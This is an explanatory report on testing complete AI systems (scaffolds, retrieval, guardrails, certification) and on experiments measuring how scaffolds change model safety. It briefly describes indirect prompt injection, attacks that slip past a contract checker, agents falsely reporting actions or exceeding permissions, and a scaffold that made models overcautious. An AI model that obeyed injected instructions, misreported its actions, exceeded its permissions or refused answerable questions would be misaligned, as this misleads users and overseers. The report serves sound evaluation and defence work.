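# Evaluating complete AI systems with their tools, retrieval and scaffolding

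## Models, systems and what certifying one would mean

Evaluating an AI system means testing the complete product, including its software, information sources and permissions as well as the trained network at its centre. That network is the *model*, which turns an input, usually text, into an output. The *AI system* is the product people use, which combines the model with instructions, documents, tools and checks. Examples include a chatbot on an airline's website and an assistant that issues refunds.

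According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), much current testing work concerns the safety of general-purpose models rather than the reliability of finished applications. The foundation, a Singapore body that develops AI testing tools, tried to narrow this gap by pairing 17 organisations that run such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The gap matters most to someone who wants to vouch for a product, because they need to know whether tests of the parts can support a certificate for the whole.

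In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment" to mean different things. They reserve *testing* for running a model or system on selected cases, and use *evaluation* for any assessment against criteria, whether or not it involves running the model or system. They also explain why evaluation should look beyond the model. A network that recognises objects well enough for parking does not make a self-driving car safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

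### One request, followed through

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads the shop's policy documents and can pay refunds. An *agent* is an AI system in which the model's outputs can trigger actions, often several in a row. A customer writes that a kettle bought five weeks ago has stopped heating and asks for a refund.

The message first goes to the *scaffold*, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, passes it information and carries out its actions. Some sources call this a harness. The scaffold starts the model's input with the shop's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which say to be polite, follow the refund policy and never discuss another customer's order. It then adds a list of tools, here one function that looks up an order and one that pays a refund. The next step is *retrieval*, in which a search program compares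 the customer's message with the policy documents, fetches the closest passages and places them in the input. In this example, it fetches one passage that allows returns of unwanted goods within 30 days and another that allows refunds for faulty goods within a year. The model runs only after these steps.

The model's first output is structured text naming the look-up tool and an order number. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the look-up and adds the result to the input: kettle, €40, delivered 36 days ago, no earlier refund. It then calls the model again, and this time the output names the refund tool and the amount, €40. The proposed payment must first pass a *guardrail*, meaning a filter, permission or check outside the model that can block inputs, outputs or actions. This one confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, compares the amount with the price paid and sends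 anything above €100 to a member of staff. The payment goes through, and a third call to the model produces a message telling the customer.

A run's *trajectory* is the whole sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. A *configuration* is the exact combination of model version, scaffold, tools, guardrails and settings, so if the shop raises the €100 limit to €200, it is running a different configuration.

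The model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into a payment. So the agent can fail even when the model does nothing wrong. If the search program had fetched only the 30-day rule, a refusal would have been correct according to the text the model was given, but the customer would still have lost €40.

Other products contain much the same parts. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists an input filter, a system prompt, an external knowledge base, a large language model (LLM) and an output filter. In an agent, the output filter may also check tool calls before they run. The EU AI Act likewise treats models as components of AI systems, not as systems on their own, and the European Commission considers that an agent will typically count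 as a system.

### The same fault at three levels

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a July 2026 guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives examples of how hallucination may differ between models and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy. In an agent, hallucination may lead to the wrong refund being issued.

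Errors have more serious consequences from model to agent, and the standard of correctness changes too. A treaty date can be checked against the public record, and an error takes a small fraction off a benchmark score. A statement about refunds has to be checked against one shop's policy on a particular day, which general knowledge doesn't supply. Testing the agent also means checking the payment system. Suppose the model invents a 60-day return period for unwanted goods and the agent refunds €40 because of it. The guardrail in the constructed example would allow this, since the order is real and the sum is under the limit. The guide also lists failures that have no counterpart in a question-and-answer test, such as an agent falsely reporting that it has taken an action or exceeding its permissions.

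A dispute over an Air Canada chatbot illustrates the middle level. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed, treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

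Air Canada never disclosed what kind of program the chatbot was, and a scripted menu could have produced the same answer, so the case is not evidence about language models. It does show that the fault lay in a contradiction between the chatbot and a policy page on the same website. A tester who examined the chatbot without that page would have had no reason to mark the answer wrong.

### Four kinds of test

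Tests differ in how much of the system is present and how much of its surroundings the tester controls.

| Test | What the tester holds fixed | What the tester measures | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Everything around one part: the tester supplies its inputs directly | That part's output | How often the search program fetches the right policy passage |
| Integration test | Everything around two or more joined parts | Whether one part passes on what the next one needs | Whether a model output naming €40 becomes a €40 payment on the right order |
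| System test | The complete configuration, the tasks and a copy of the working environment | The final result and the trajectory | Whether simulated customers get the refunds the policy allows |
| Field evaluation | At most the configuration; real users and events vary freely | What happens in use | Wrong payments, complaints, cases that staff had to correct |

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so even in a component test, the tester has to choose a prompt and a rule for picking words before there is any output to grade. A benchmark score is therefore a result for a very small system rather than for the model alone, and that system is usually quite unlike the product.

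IMDA describes two ways to test a component: running it in isolation, or running the whole application with and without it. The second shows what the component contributes and may reveal interactions that an isolated test misses. IMDA recommends component tests even when the finished application performs well, because a correct answer can hide a fault, such as a search that fetched irrelevant documents. The shop's agent might approve the kettle refund using general knowledge of how shops work, then make a mistake on the first rule that is specific to this shop.

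Integration gets little attention. Xia and colleagues call the joining of AI and non-AI parts critical but leave it outside their taxonomy. IMDA presents its kit as a complement to standard software testing, which it says includes integration tests. Leaving integration to standard tests works for the link between the scaffold and the payment service, where engineers can specify exactly what a valid message looks like. It works less well where retrieved text enters the model, because nobody can specify in advance every passage that might arrive or every effect it might have.

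Field evaluation involves people. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of a model's outputs from "contextual" evaluations, which measure effects on users' behaviour, their decisions or connected systems. The contextual group is broader than field evaluation because it includes *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, and controlled studies of people working with and without a model. CSET notes that participants differ in expertise, and even in mood on the day, which makes causes hard to establish and studies hard to compare. Field evaluation has the same difficulty. Pilots with early users and A/B tests, which show two versions to real users, fall between a system test and full field evaluation. IMDA counts both as possible steps before launch.

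### Setting up a system test

Singapore AISI's guide adapts IMDA's kit for complete systems. It begins with the risks: what the system can do, which failures its guardrails don't cover, and what happens if a guardrail fails. For the refund agent, these would include misquoting policies, paying the wrong person and leaking another customer's address. They would also include *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the system reads, such as a document attached to a complaint.

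**The environment** should match real operation. Testers should reach the system the way customers do, with the same tools, filters, guardrails and memory of earlier conversations as the live version. They should also isolate it, so that a test refund moves no money. These two aims conflict. A stand-in payment service that always reports success is safe and easy to build, but testers can't see what the agent does when the real service times out. The institute lists tools that fail or return malformed results as a separate risk, so a good test environment has to reproduce those failures too.

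**The tasks** should reflect the system's purpose, cover the relevant topics and kinds of failure, and resemble what people really write. Here that means vague messages, angry ones, honest mistakes and attempted fraud. IMDA says no fixed number of test prompts is right for every case, but suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Sets of this size catch common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent test cases reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even 200 cases without a failure are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. For a hypothetical shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, that could mean 150 errors a month. This calculation assumes that the test cases are a representative sample of real requests.

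IMDA underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare faults. It estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The formula above gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would reveal such a fault only about 63 per cent of the time.

**The measures** should cover both the outcome and the route to it. Outcome measures include accuracy, the rate of data leaks and the *attack success rate* (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim). Trajectory measures include whether the agent used the right tool and how much of a task it completed. The institute recommends checking the exact sequence of tool calls when the workflow is fixed, but prefers to check milestones and the final state of the records when an agent may reach its goal by several paths. The shop would need both kinds of check. Its agent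 has to look up the order before paying, so an agent that skipped the lookup should fail the test even if it happened to pay the correct €40. The institute also wants testers to compare what an agent did with what it claimed to have done.

The results then need grading. Fixed rules can check a sum of money. For tone or helpfulness, testers often use a second language model, which is cheap at scale but can vary between runs and may share the biases of the system under test. The institute considers human graders the most reliable, though slow, and suggests combining methods.

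The thresholds are the hardest part to standardise. The institute offers two approaches. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and if testing finds one, the developer must fix it and test again. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, human staff or similar products. A shop might allow no payments to strangers but accept clumsy wording as often as its staff produce it. Both approaches have weaknesses. A system can easily get through a small test without an observed failure, and a comparison with one shop's staff is of very little use to another shop. The institute lists the comparability of results as an open problem, and it asks for monitoring after launch because behaviour may shift as users and connected services change. Its guide offers practical advice but no data on whether systems tested this way fail less often.

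### What a certificate has to state

Certification requires more than a good test result. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines it as a statement by a third party that an object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as a user. If the shop or its supplier issues the statement, the standard calls it a declaration. The object can be a product, a process, a system or a combination of these. The requirements must be stated, but they can be general or detailed.

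The European Union Agency for Railways' *Scope of certification* reproduces a related standard's definition of scope, which covers the product, the certification scheme and the standards applied, with their publication dates. For AI systems that go through one of the EU's assessment procedures, the European Commission's *Annex 7* requires a certificate to include the data needed to identify the system, the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for the certificate's validity. The EU AI Act's *Article 44* limits that validity to four or five years, depending on the category of system, and allows an extension only after re-assessment.

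Under these rules, a certificate has four parts: an object, a requirement, conditions and a period of validity. The entries below, again invented, show what these parts might look like for the refund agent.

| Part | Entry for the refund agent | What a test report on the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model version, scaffold version, two tools, the guardrail with its €100 limit, the instructions and the policy documents of 1 June | The model version |
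| Requirement | Pays refunds only where the policy of 1 June allows them, and reports its actions truthfully | Scores on general tasks, such as factual questions |
| Conditions | Logged-in customers, messages in English, staff on hand for claims above €100 | The prompts and settings of the test |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until a listed part changes | The date of the test |

The first row is contentious because someone has to decide where the object ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, responded when regulators objected to its system on privacy grounds. The company argued that its algorithm was a neutral tool because it was separate from the database of facial data. Clearview fared better in the United States than in Europe mostly because of differences in privacy law, but any supplier could make the same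 argument when its model passes its tests and the product built on it does harm. The shop has a milder version of this problem with its policy documents. If they are part of the object, every revision calls the certificate into question, but if they are left out, the certificate covers an agent whose refund rules can change overnight.

Moving from the right-hand column to the middle one requires an argument that what testers found in the model still holds once the shop has built its agent around it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites research in which adding retrieval, or slightly changing the system prompt, made models less safe, so nobody can assume that the findings carry over. Can evidence about the model, perhaps combined with similar evidence about every other part, fill in all four entries for the system, or does someone have to test the configuration itself?

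## When results for the parts carry over to the whole

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent has a good test report for every part: the search program, the model, the scaffold, the guardrail and the payment service. To get from those reports to a certificate for the agent, the supplier needs an argument with four premises:

1. Each part met its own requirement in its tests.
2. If every part meets its requirement, the system meets its requirement too.
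3. The parts will operate under the conditions in which the testers examined them.
4. The parts stay the same after the tests.

If all four premises hold, nobody has to test the assembled agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 262 papers to examine how well this kind of argument fits agents. It describes five mismatches between the assumptions of component-focused testing and how agents behave, each of which weakens at least one premise. The list is the researchers' own synthesis, not a measured result, despite the size of the survey. The paper also acknowledges that the step from parts to whole was never treated as automatic in classical practice.

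### The premises in the refund agent

A tester can easily check whether the guardrail meets its requirement, because the €100 limit is a line of code and can be tested with €99.99, €100 and €100.01. The model is harder to check. The same complaint can produce different outputs on different runs, which Mirto and colleagues call the determinacy mismatch, so a test gives a success rate, but the argument requires a pass. They also describe a specification mismatch, which here means that much of what the shop wants from the model, such as passing a case to staff "when appropriate", has no complete written definition. A tester can still score the model on 200 sample complaints. If it gets, say, 97 per cent of them right, the supplier can claim roughly that rate for similar complaints, which is less than the first premise requires.

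A system can fail to meet its requirements even when every part meets its own. Suppose the payment service refunds €40 for the kettle, but its confirmation arrives late and the scaffold records a timeout. The scaffold then retries once, as its specification requires. The second request also passes the guardrail's checks, and the customer receives €80 for a €40 kettle. All three parts met their specifications, but no specification limited the total refunded on an order, because each described one part handling one request. Mirto and colleagues' decomposition mismatch covers such failures, which arise from how an agent's planning, memory, tools and users work together.

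Two recent papers prove that safety results for the parts do not always carry over to the whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers two agents that can reach a forbidden capability only by combining their different capabilities. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a property as compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper then constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, in which each agent is safe by itself but a pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j.

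A certifier therefore cannot sort safe pairs from unsafe ones with a list of approved agents. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ with β₁, all four would have to be on the list, which would then also admit the unsafe pair α₁ and β₁. Both papers rely on constructed examples, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* calls its own intentionally minimal. These examples rule out a general guarantee but don't show how often real combinations go wrong.

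The premise about operating conditions is harder to meet than it seems, because each part's conditions include the other parts. The supplier may have tested the model with the correct policy passage already in its input. In the shop, the model receives whatever the search program fetches, along with the customer's words and any attached documents. Mirto and colleagues' concept of environment mismatch also covers outside services, changing data and people's reactions, none of which a fixed test set-up copies fully.

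The parts also change over time, which is the temporal mismatch. The provider updates the model, the shop rewrites its policy, and an agent that remembers earlier conversations changes as it runs. A result can become outdated even if the agent never fails the test that produced it, so the supplier needs a rule for when to stop relying on old results. Only 14 of the 262 papers had this problem as their main concern, the fewest for any of the survey's five categories.

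Some of these difficulties are much older than language models. Engineers have long tested concurrent programs that behave differently from run to run, and vehicles whose behaviour depends on their surroundings. Mirto and colleagues consider three difficulties new or much worse in agents: the open-ended range of actions, memory that alters behaviour, and parts that communicate in ordinary language.

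### Stating what each part assumes

*Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method from software verification, deals with the conditions each part needs. A part's *contract* consists of an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about how it behaves when A holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the method to agents. In the paper's notation, a part M satisfies its contract if all its behaviours lie within G ∪ Ā, where Ā stands for every case in which the assumption fails. A part whose assumption fails can therefore do anything without breaking its contract. The integrator, who assembles the system, has to show that each part's assumption holds, using the guarantees of the neighbouring parts and facts about the surroundings.

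One example is a refund agent whose contract requires an approval before any refund and limits the amount to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, a checking program rejects the call before any money moves. Another contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the data are invalid, the checker reports a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent, so the operator knows to look at the policy service.

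The guardrail in the shop's agent could have a contract of the same kind. The contract's assumption might be that each payment request carries a genuine order number and that the price on record is correct. An engineer can check both against the order database.

A contract for the model might say that, if the input contains the rule that applies to the complaint and no text that would mislead the model, then the model proposes a refund only where the rule allows one. The assumption about the input is hard to state precisely and harder to prove. To know which rule applies, a checker would have to work out whether the kettle is faulty or merely unwanted, which is most of the job the shop bought the model to do. The condition about misleading text is even harder to check, because whether a sentence misleads depends on how this particular model reacts to it. No test of the sentence's form can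 establish that, and customers can write anything they like. The integrator could drop the assumption and require correct behaviour on every possible input, but then nobody could show that the model meets the guarantee. Mirto and colleagues make the related point that ordinary language between the parts works as a contract that nobody has formally specified and that can change without notice.

A partial way out is to let contracts hold with some probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. They argue that no single check is enough because the necessary information arrives at different times. In the refund agent, software can confirm that a customer has logged in before it looks anything up, but it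 can confirm the price only afterwards. Their position paper uses a care robot as its example and sketches a design, so it offers no evidence that the architecture works in practice. Its probability rules are useful all the same. For three guarantees, the chain rule gives

P(G₁ and G₂ and G₃) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ and G₂).

The vertical bar means "given that". To estimate the second factor, a tester has to run the second part on outputs the first part produces when it works, rather than on an unrelated set of inputs. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to estimate these probabilities when test runs aren't independent, and how to keep the bounds valid as conditions drift.

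### Chains of steps and layers of safeguards

The effect of correlations between failures depends on how the parts fit together. If a difficult refund dispute takes the agent 20 steps, each correct 99 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 per cent. Nearly one such dispute in five would contain a mistake, even though the component report would show 99 per cent accuracy for every step.

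Without the assumption of independence, the worst case is only slightly lower than the figure with it. Bensalem and colleagues use a standard bound that requires only the separate success rates. The chance that everything works is at least one minus the sum of the failure rates. For 20 steps at 99 per cent each, that is 1 − 20 × 0.01, or 80 per cent. If all the mistakes fell in the same disputes, the figure would be 99 per cent. The bound becomes useless with weaker parts, since at 95 per cent per step it drops to zero.

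An agent can also issue a correct refund without a flawless run, for example by detecting a failed look-up and trying again. The whole system may therefore succeed more often than the product of its parts' success rates suggests.

When safeguards back each other up, the overall result depends far more on whether their failures are connected. Suppose the model fails to refuse 5 per cent of harmful requests, and an input filter fails to block 10 per cent of them. A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past both. If the failures are independent, 0.5 per cent of harmful requests succeed (0.05 × 0.10). If the filter misses every request that the model also misses, 5 per cent succeed, the same as with no filter. Separate tests of the model and the filter would give the same results in both cases, although out of 10,000 harmful requests, 50 would succeed in the first case and 500 in the second.

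Failures may well coincide, because requests that are hard for one language model are often hard for another. A fraudster might write in a language that both handle badly, or spread a request over several innocent-looking messages. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that redundancy protects against random failures but does little against failures with a shared cause. They describe a Lockheed L-1011 whose three engines were meant to cover for each other. All three lost oil pressure because mechanics had left the O-rings off their newly installed oil plugs.

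The useful figure for the shop is how often the filter misses requests that the model failed to refuse. The tester can collect those requests and run the filter on them. This small integration test takes much less work than a trial of the complete agent.

### Accidents in which no part failed

The double refund has counterparts in engineering. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England that more reliable parts would not have prevented. A computer controlled the supply of both catalyst and cooling water, and its programmers had been told to make it leave everything as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did as specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling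 water. The flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through a relief valve.

Leveson concludes that safety is an *emergent property*, arising from the interaction of a system's parts within an environment. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, meaning the probability that it meets its specification under given conditions, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Dulac and colleagues also note that highly safe systems need not be highly reliable. For example, an agent whose model often proposes wrong refunds could be reasonably safe, though perhaps not very useful, if staff reviewed every payment.

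Leveson's remedy for emergent hazards is to identify the dangerous interactions and constrain them, which engineers can do partly by analysing the design. Someone who read the reactor's alarm rule next to its cooling procedure could have found the danger without running the plant. Her argument rules out certifying a system from isolated tests alone, but it allows certification based on the parts together with an account of how they connect. It also counts against relying on a laboratory test of the complete system if the laboratory differs from the place of use.

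Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case about language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The text can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm comes from the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A model that refused to write any such message would also refuse much legitimate work. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

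They limit the claim in ways that are often lost when it is repeated as a slogan. The essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, including bias and prompt injection. They want models to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material, and they consider red-teaming models worthwhile. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. The two positions differ fairly little in practice, and neither gives the refund agent's supplier a reason to treat a model's refusal rate as the agent's fraud rate.

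*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) proposes the term *cascade* for interactions that build up along a series of parts. In its hypothetical example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's wellbeing chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. The employee's passing remark ends up as a formal report. Testing the language model alone would miss the problem, because its reply suits the crisis described in its input.

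Neumann and Singh distinguish this *component cascade* from a *stakeholder cascade*, in which different organisations control different parts and can usually see only their own. Under the contracts above, the shop may have to show that the model's assumptions hold even though one company runs the model, another runs the filter, and neither reveals how its product works. This is harder still when an agent chooses its tools during a run, because the chain of parts may differ from one customer to the next. Neumann and Singh illustrate the concept but don't measure how common cascades are. They want audits of cascades to complement evaluations of models.

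### The case for testing the parts

Component tests find the source of a fault, which system tests often can't do. Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount in 18 of 100 test disputes. The cause could be the search program, the model's reading of the policy, or the code that copies the amount. Testing each part narrows it down. Neumann and Singh themselves criticize treating a finished application as a black box because it shows outcomes but not how they came about.

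Parts are also cheaper to test, and conventional software gives the same result each time. An engineer can run the guardrail's code on about 92,000 cases in minutes, which is enough to be almost sure of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Testing as many complete refund conversations would require several model calls for each one, simulated customers and someone to grade the results.

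Engineers can sometimes prove that a part has a property instead of relying on sampling, but proofs about whole systems quickly become unmanageable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that exhaustive checking of agents' plans is limited by the number of possible states. Contracts between parts help. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool that gives each function in a program its own assumptions and guarantees, then checks the functions separately. It found bugs in real device drivers that checking the whole program at once could not reach. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a scaffold whose rules about which data may influence which outputs have a machine-checked proof. The guarantee carries over to every agent built on that scaffold.

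System testing also has a coverage problem, because the number of configurations grows much faster than the number of parts. Suppose a supplier lets customers choose one of six models and one of four scaffolds, and switch each of ten tools on or off. There are only 20 parts to test separately, but they combine into 6 × 4 × 2¹⁰ = 24,576 configurations. Running 100 test cases on each configuration would take almost 2.5 million runs, and a new version of one model would make a sixth of them out of date.

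The supplier can still check many interactions without trying every combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial interaction testing, an established method for finding faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. In this example, 24 well-chosen configurations can include every pair of settings at least once. They could miss a fault that requires three particular settings, or one that requires an unusual customer message as well as particular settings. A shop that certifies a single fixed configuration avoids the problem until something changes, but a supplier with thousands of versions has to draw conclusions about untested configurations from the ones it tested. As with conclusions drawn from component tests, this requires an assumption about how the parts combine.

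Xiao and colleagues offer some evidence that contracts can carry over from one model to another. They used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven fields such as banking and hotels. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no enforcement, the agent completed 91 per cent of the permitted tasks but correctly stopped only 32 per cent of the forbidden ones. With a contract checker between the model and its tools, it completed 90 per cent of the permitted tasks and stopped 98 per cent of the forbidden ones. With the procedures in the prompt, it stopped 94 per cent of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64 per cent of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks stopped fell to 45 per cent using the prompt but stayed at 98 per cent using the checker.

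The test conditions favoured the checker. SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit rules and numerical thresholds, and few organisations could state theirs so precisely. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for their program. The result is still plausible because the checker examines tool calls and applies the same rules whichever model produced them.

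The same feature sets its limits. For a different benchmark of customer-service agents, the researchers encoded 37 policy rules that software could check from the tools' names, their inputs and the order of the calls, and left out rules that needed facts from the database. In a test with hidden instructions, 82 per cent of the attacks that got past the checker involved no malicious tool call, and many of them changed only what the agent said. A checker of this kind could stop the double refund by keeping a running total for each order, but it could not detect whether the agent had misread a complaint about a kettle.

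Tests of the parts can establish some of the refund agent's requirements but not others. Tests of the guardrail can show that the agent makes no payment above €100 without staff approval, however the model behaves, provided that the agent has no other route to the payment service and that staff approvals are genuine. The requirement to give refunds only where the policy allows them depends on how the model reads a complaint and a policy passage together, and inferring that from tests of the parts requires an assumption that nobody has managed to state.

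Designers can move requirements from one group to the other. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of US air traffic control largely to deliberate separation. The system divides the airspace into sectors, limits the handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. The shop could similarly make customers choose "faulty" or "unwanted" on a form before the agent runs. Software could then use the customer's answer to select the policy rule, and testers could check that it selected the right one. The agent would become less flexible, and some customers would tick the wrong box. If the shop keeps free text, it has to gather evidence from the configuration it intends to use, because experiments have shown that the same model can behave differently inside a different scaffold.

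## Experiments that change the scaffold and measure safety

An experimenter can measure a scaffold's effect on safety by putting the same questions to the same model directly and through the scaffold, then comparing the scores. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* with six models, three scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The models were versions available in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The experiment produced 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

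The baseline was a single call to the model with the question and the benchmark's instructions. The three scaffolds worked as follows:

- **ReAct**, short for reasoning and acting, lets the model write down a thought, ask for a tool, read the result and continue, for up to five rounds. The tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself.
- **The critic scaffold** first has the model draft an answer. It then calls the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, after which the model may revise its draft once.
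- **Map-reduce** divides the work. One call breaks the question into sub-questions, separate calls known as workers answer one each, and a last call combines their answers. The workers see only their own sub-questions, while the last call also sees the original question.

Each benchmark defines safety differently. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages describing people. Many of the passages leave the question open, so the right answer is "unknown". TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. A set drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench contains 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer. The fourth benchmark measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A fictional person describes their views and asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it avoids the answer that would please them.

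Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and he lists his departures from the plan. Software extracted the chosen option from about 81 per cent of the answers. A language model judged the rest, after a program had removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them. He also decided in advance to count results as equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay within 2 percentage points of zero. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference.

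### Small averages, large differences

Averaged over models and benchmarks, direct calls produced a safe answer 75.9 per cent of the time, ReAct 75.1 per cent and the critic scaffold 75.0 per cent. Both scaffolds passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce scored 68.6 per cent, 7.3 points lower than direct calls (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

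The 2-point margin is Gringras's judgement of the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy. Others might choose a narrower one. For the hypothetical shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, a 2-point rise in the error rate would mean 200 more mistakes.

The averages also combine quite different results. The table gives the change from direct calls, in percentage points, for questions that a model answered both ways.

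| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Only four of these twelve differences pass the equivalence test: the critic scaffold's difference on refusals, and ReAct's differences on every measure except refusals. The critic scaffold is equivalent to direct access on average because its gains on two benchmarks offset most of its loss on BBQ.

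That loss on BBQ came from excessive caution. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent, while correct "unknown" answers to the ambiguous questions rose slightly. In a follow-up, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's BBQ score stayed within 4 points of its score without a chain. With aggressive instructions to check for bias, all six models scored lower, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). The wording of the calls mattered far more than their number, so a certificate that named the scaffold without its prompts would omit what affected the scores most.

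Models also reacted differently to the same scaffold. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but the share of cases in which Opus resisted the user's view fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeated the fictional person's politics, values or opinions, and the final answers in those cases were more sycophantic. Opus repeated such details for half of the items and Llama 4 for a quarter. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so it suggests a cause but doesn't establish one.

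### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. To see what happened to the options inside the scaffolds, Gringras recorded the text of individual calls, including 150 questions that went through map-reduce. The call that split up the question and the last call each had answer options in their input in 75 of the 150 cases. The options appeared in none of 150 inputs for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The workers had therefore been answering open questions, and the last call had to match their answers to the options.

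He then ran a version that added the options to every worker's input, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus had answered 189 of them safely when called directly and 157 through ordinary map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely. DeepSeek's figures were 162, 101 and 141. The change recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss across four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the loss, because in a separate check, asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

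A scaffold that divides up a task can lose other information in the same way that it loses answer options, so the problem isn't limited to exams. Suppose the shop's agent used map-reduce for the kettle refund. The first call might produce two sub-questions: "What is the return period?" and "How long ago did the customer receive the kettle?" The workers would correctly answer 30 days and 36 days, but neither worker's input would include the fact that the kettle had stopped heating. The last call would still have the customer's message, but it would also have two confident answers that supported a refusal.

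Gringras recommends that auditors of such systems measure how often safety-critical instructions reach the workers. This integration test takes fairly little effort because software can search the recorded inputs for the relevant text. However, an instruction can reach a worker without having any effect.

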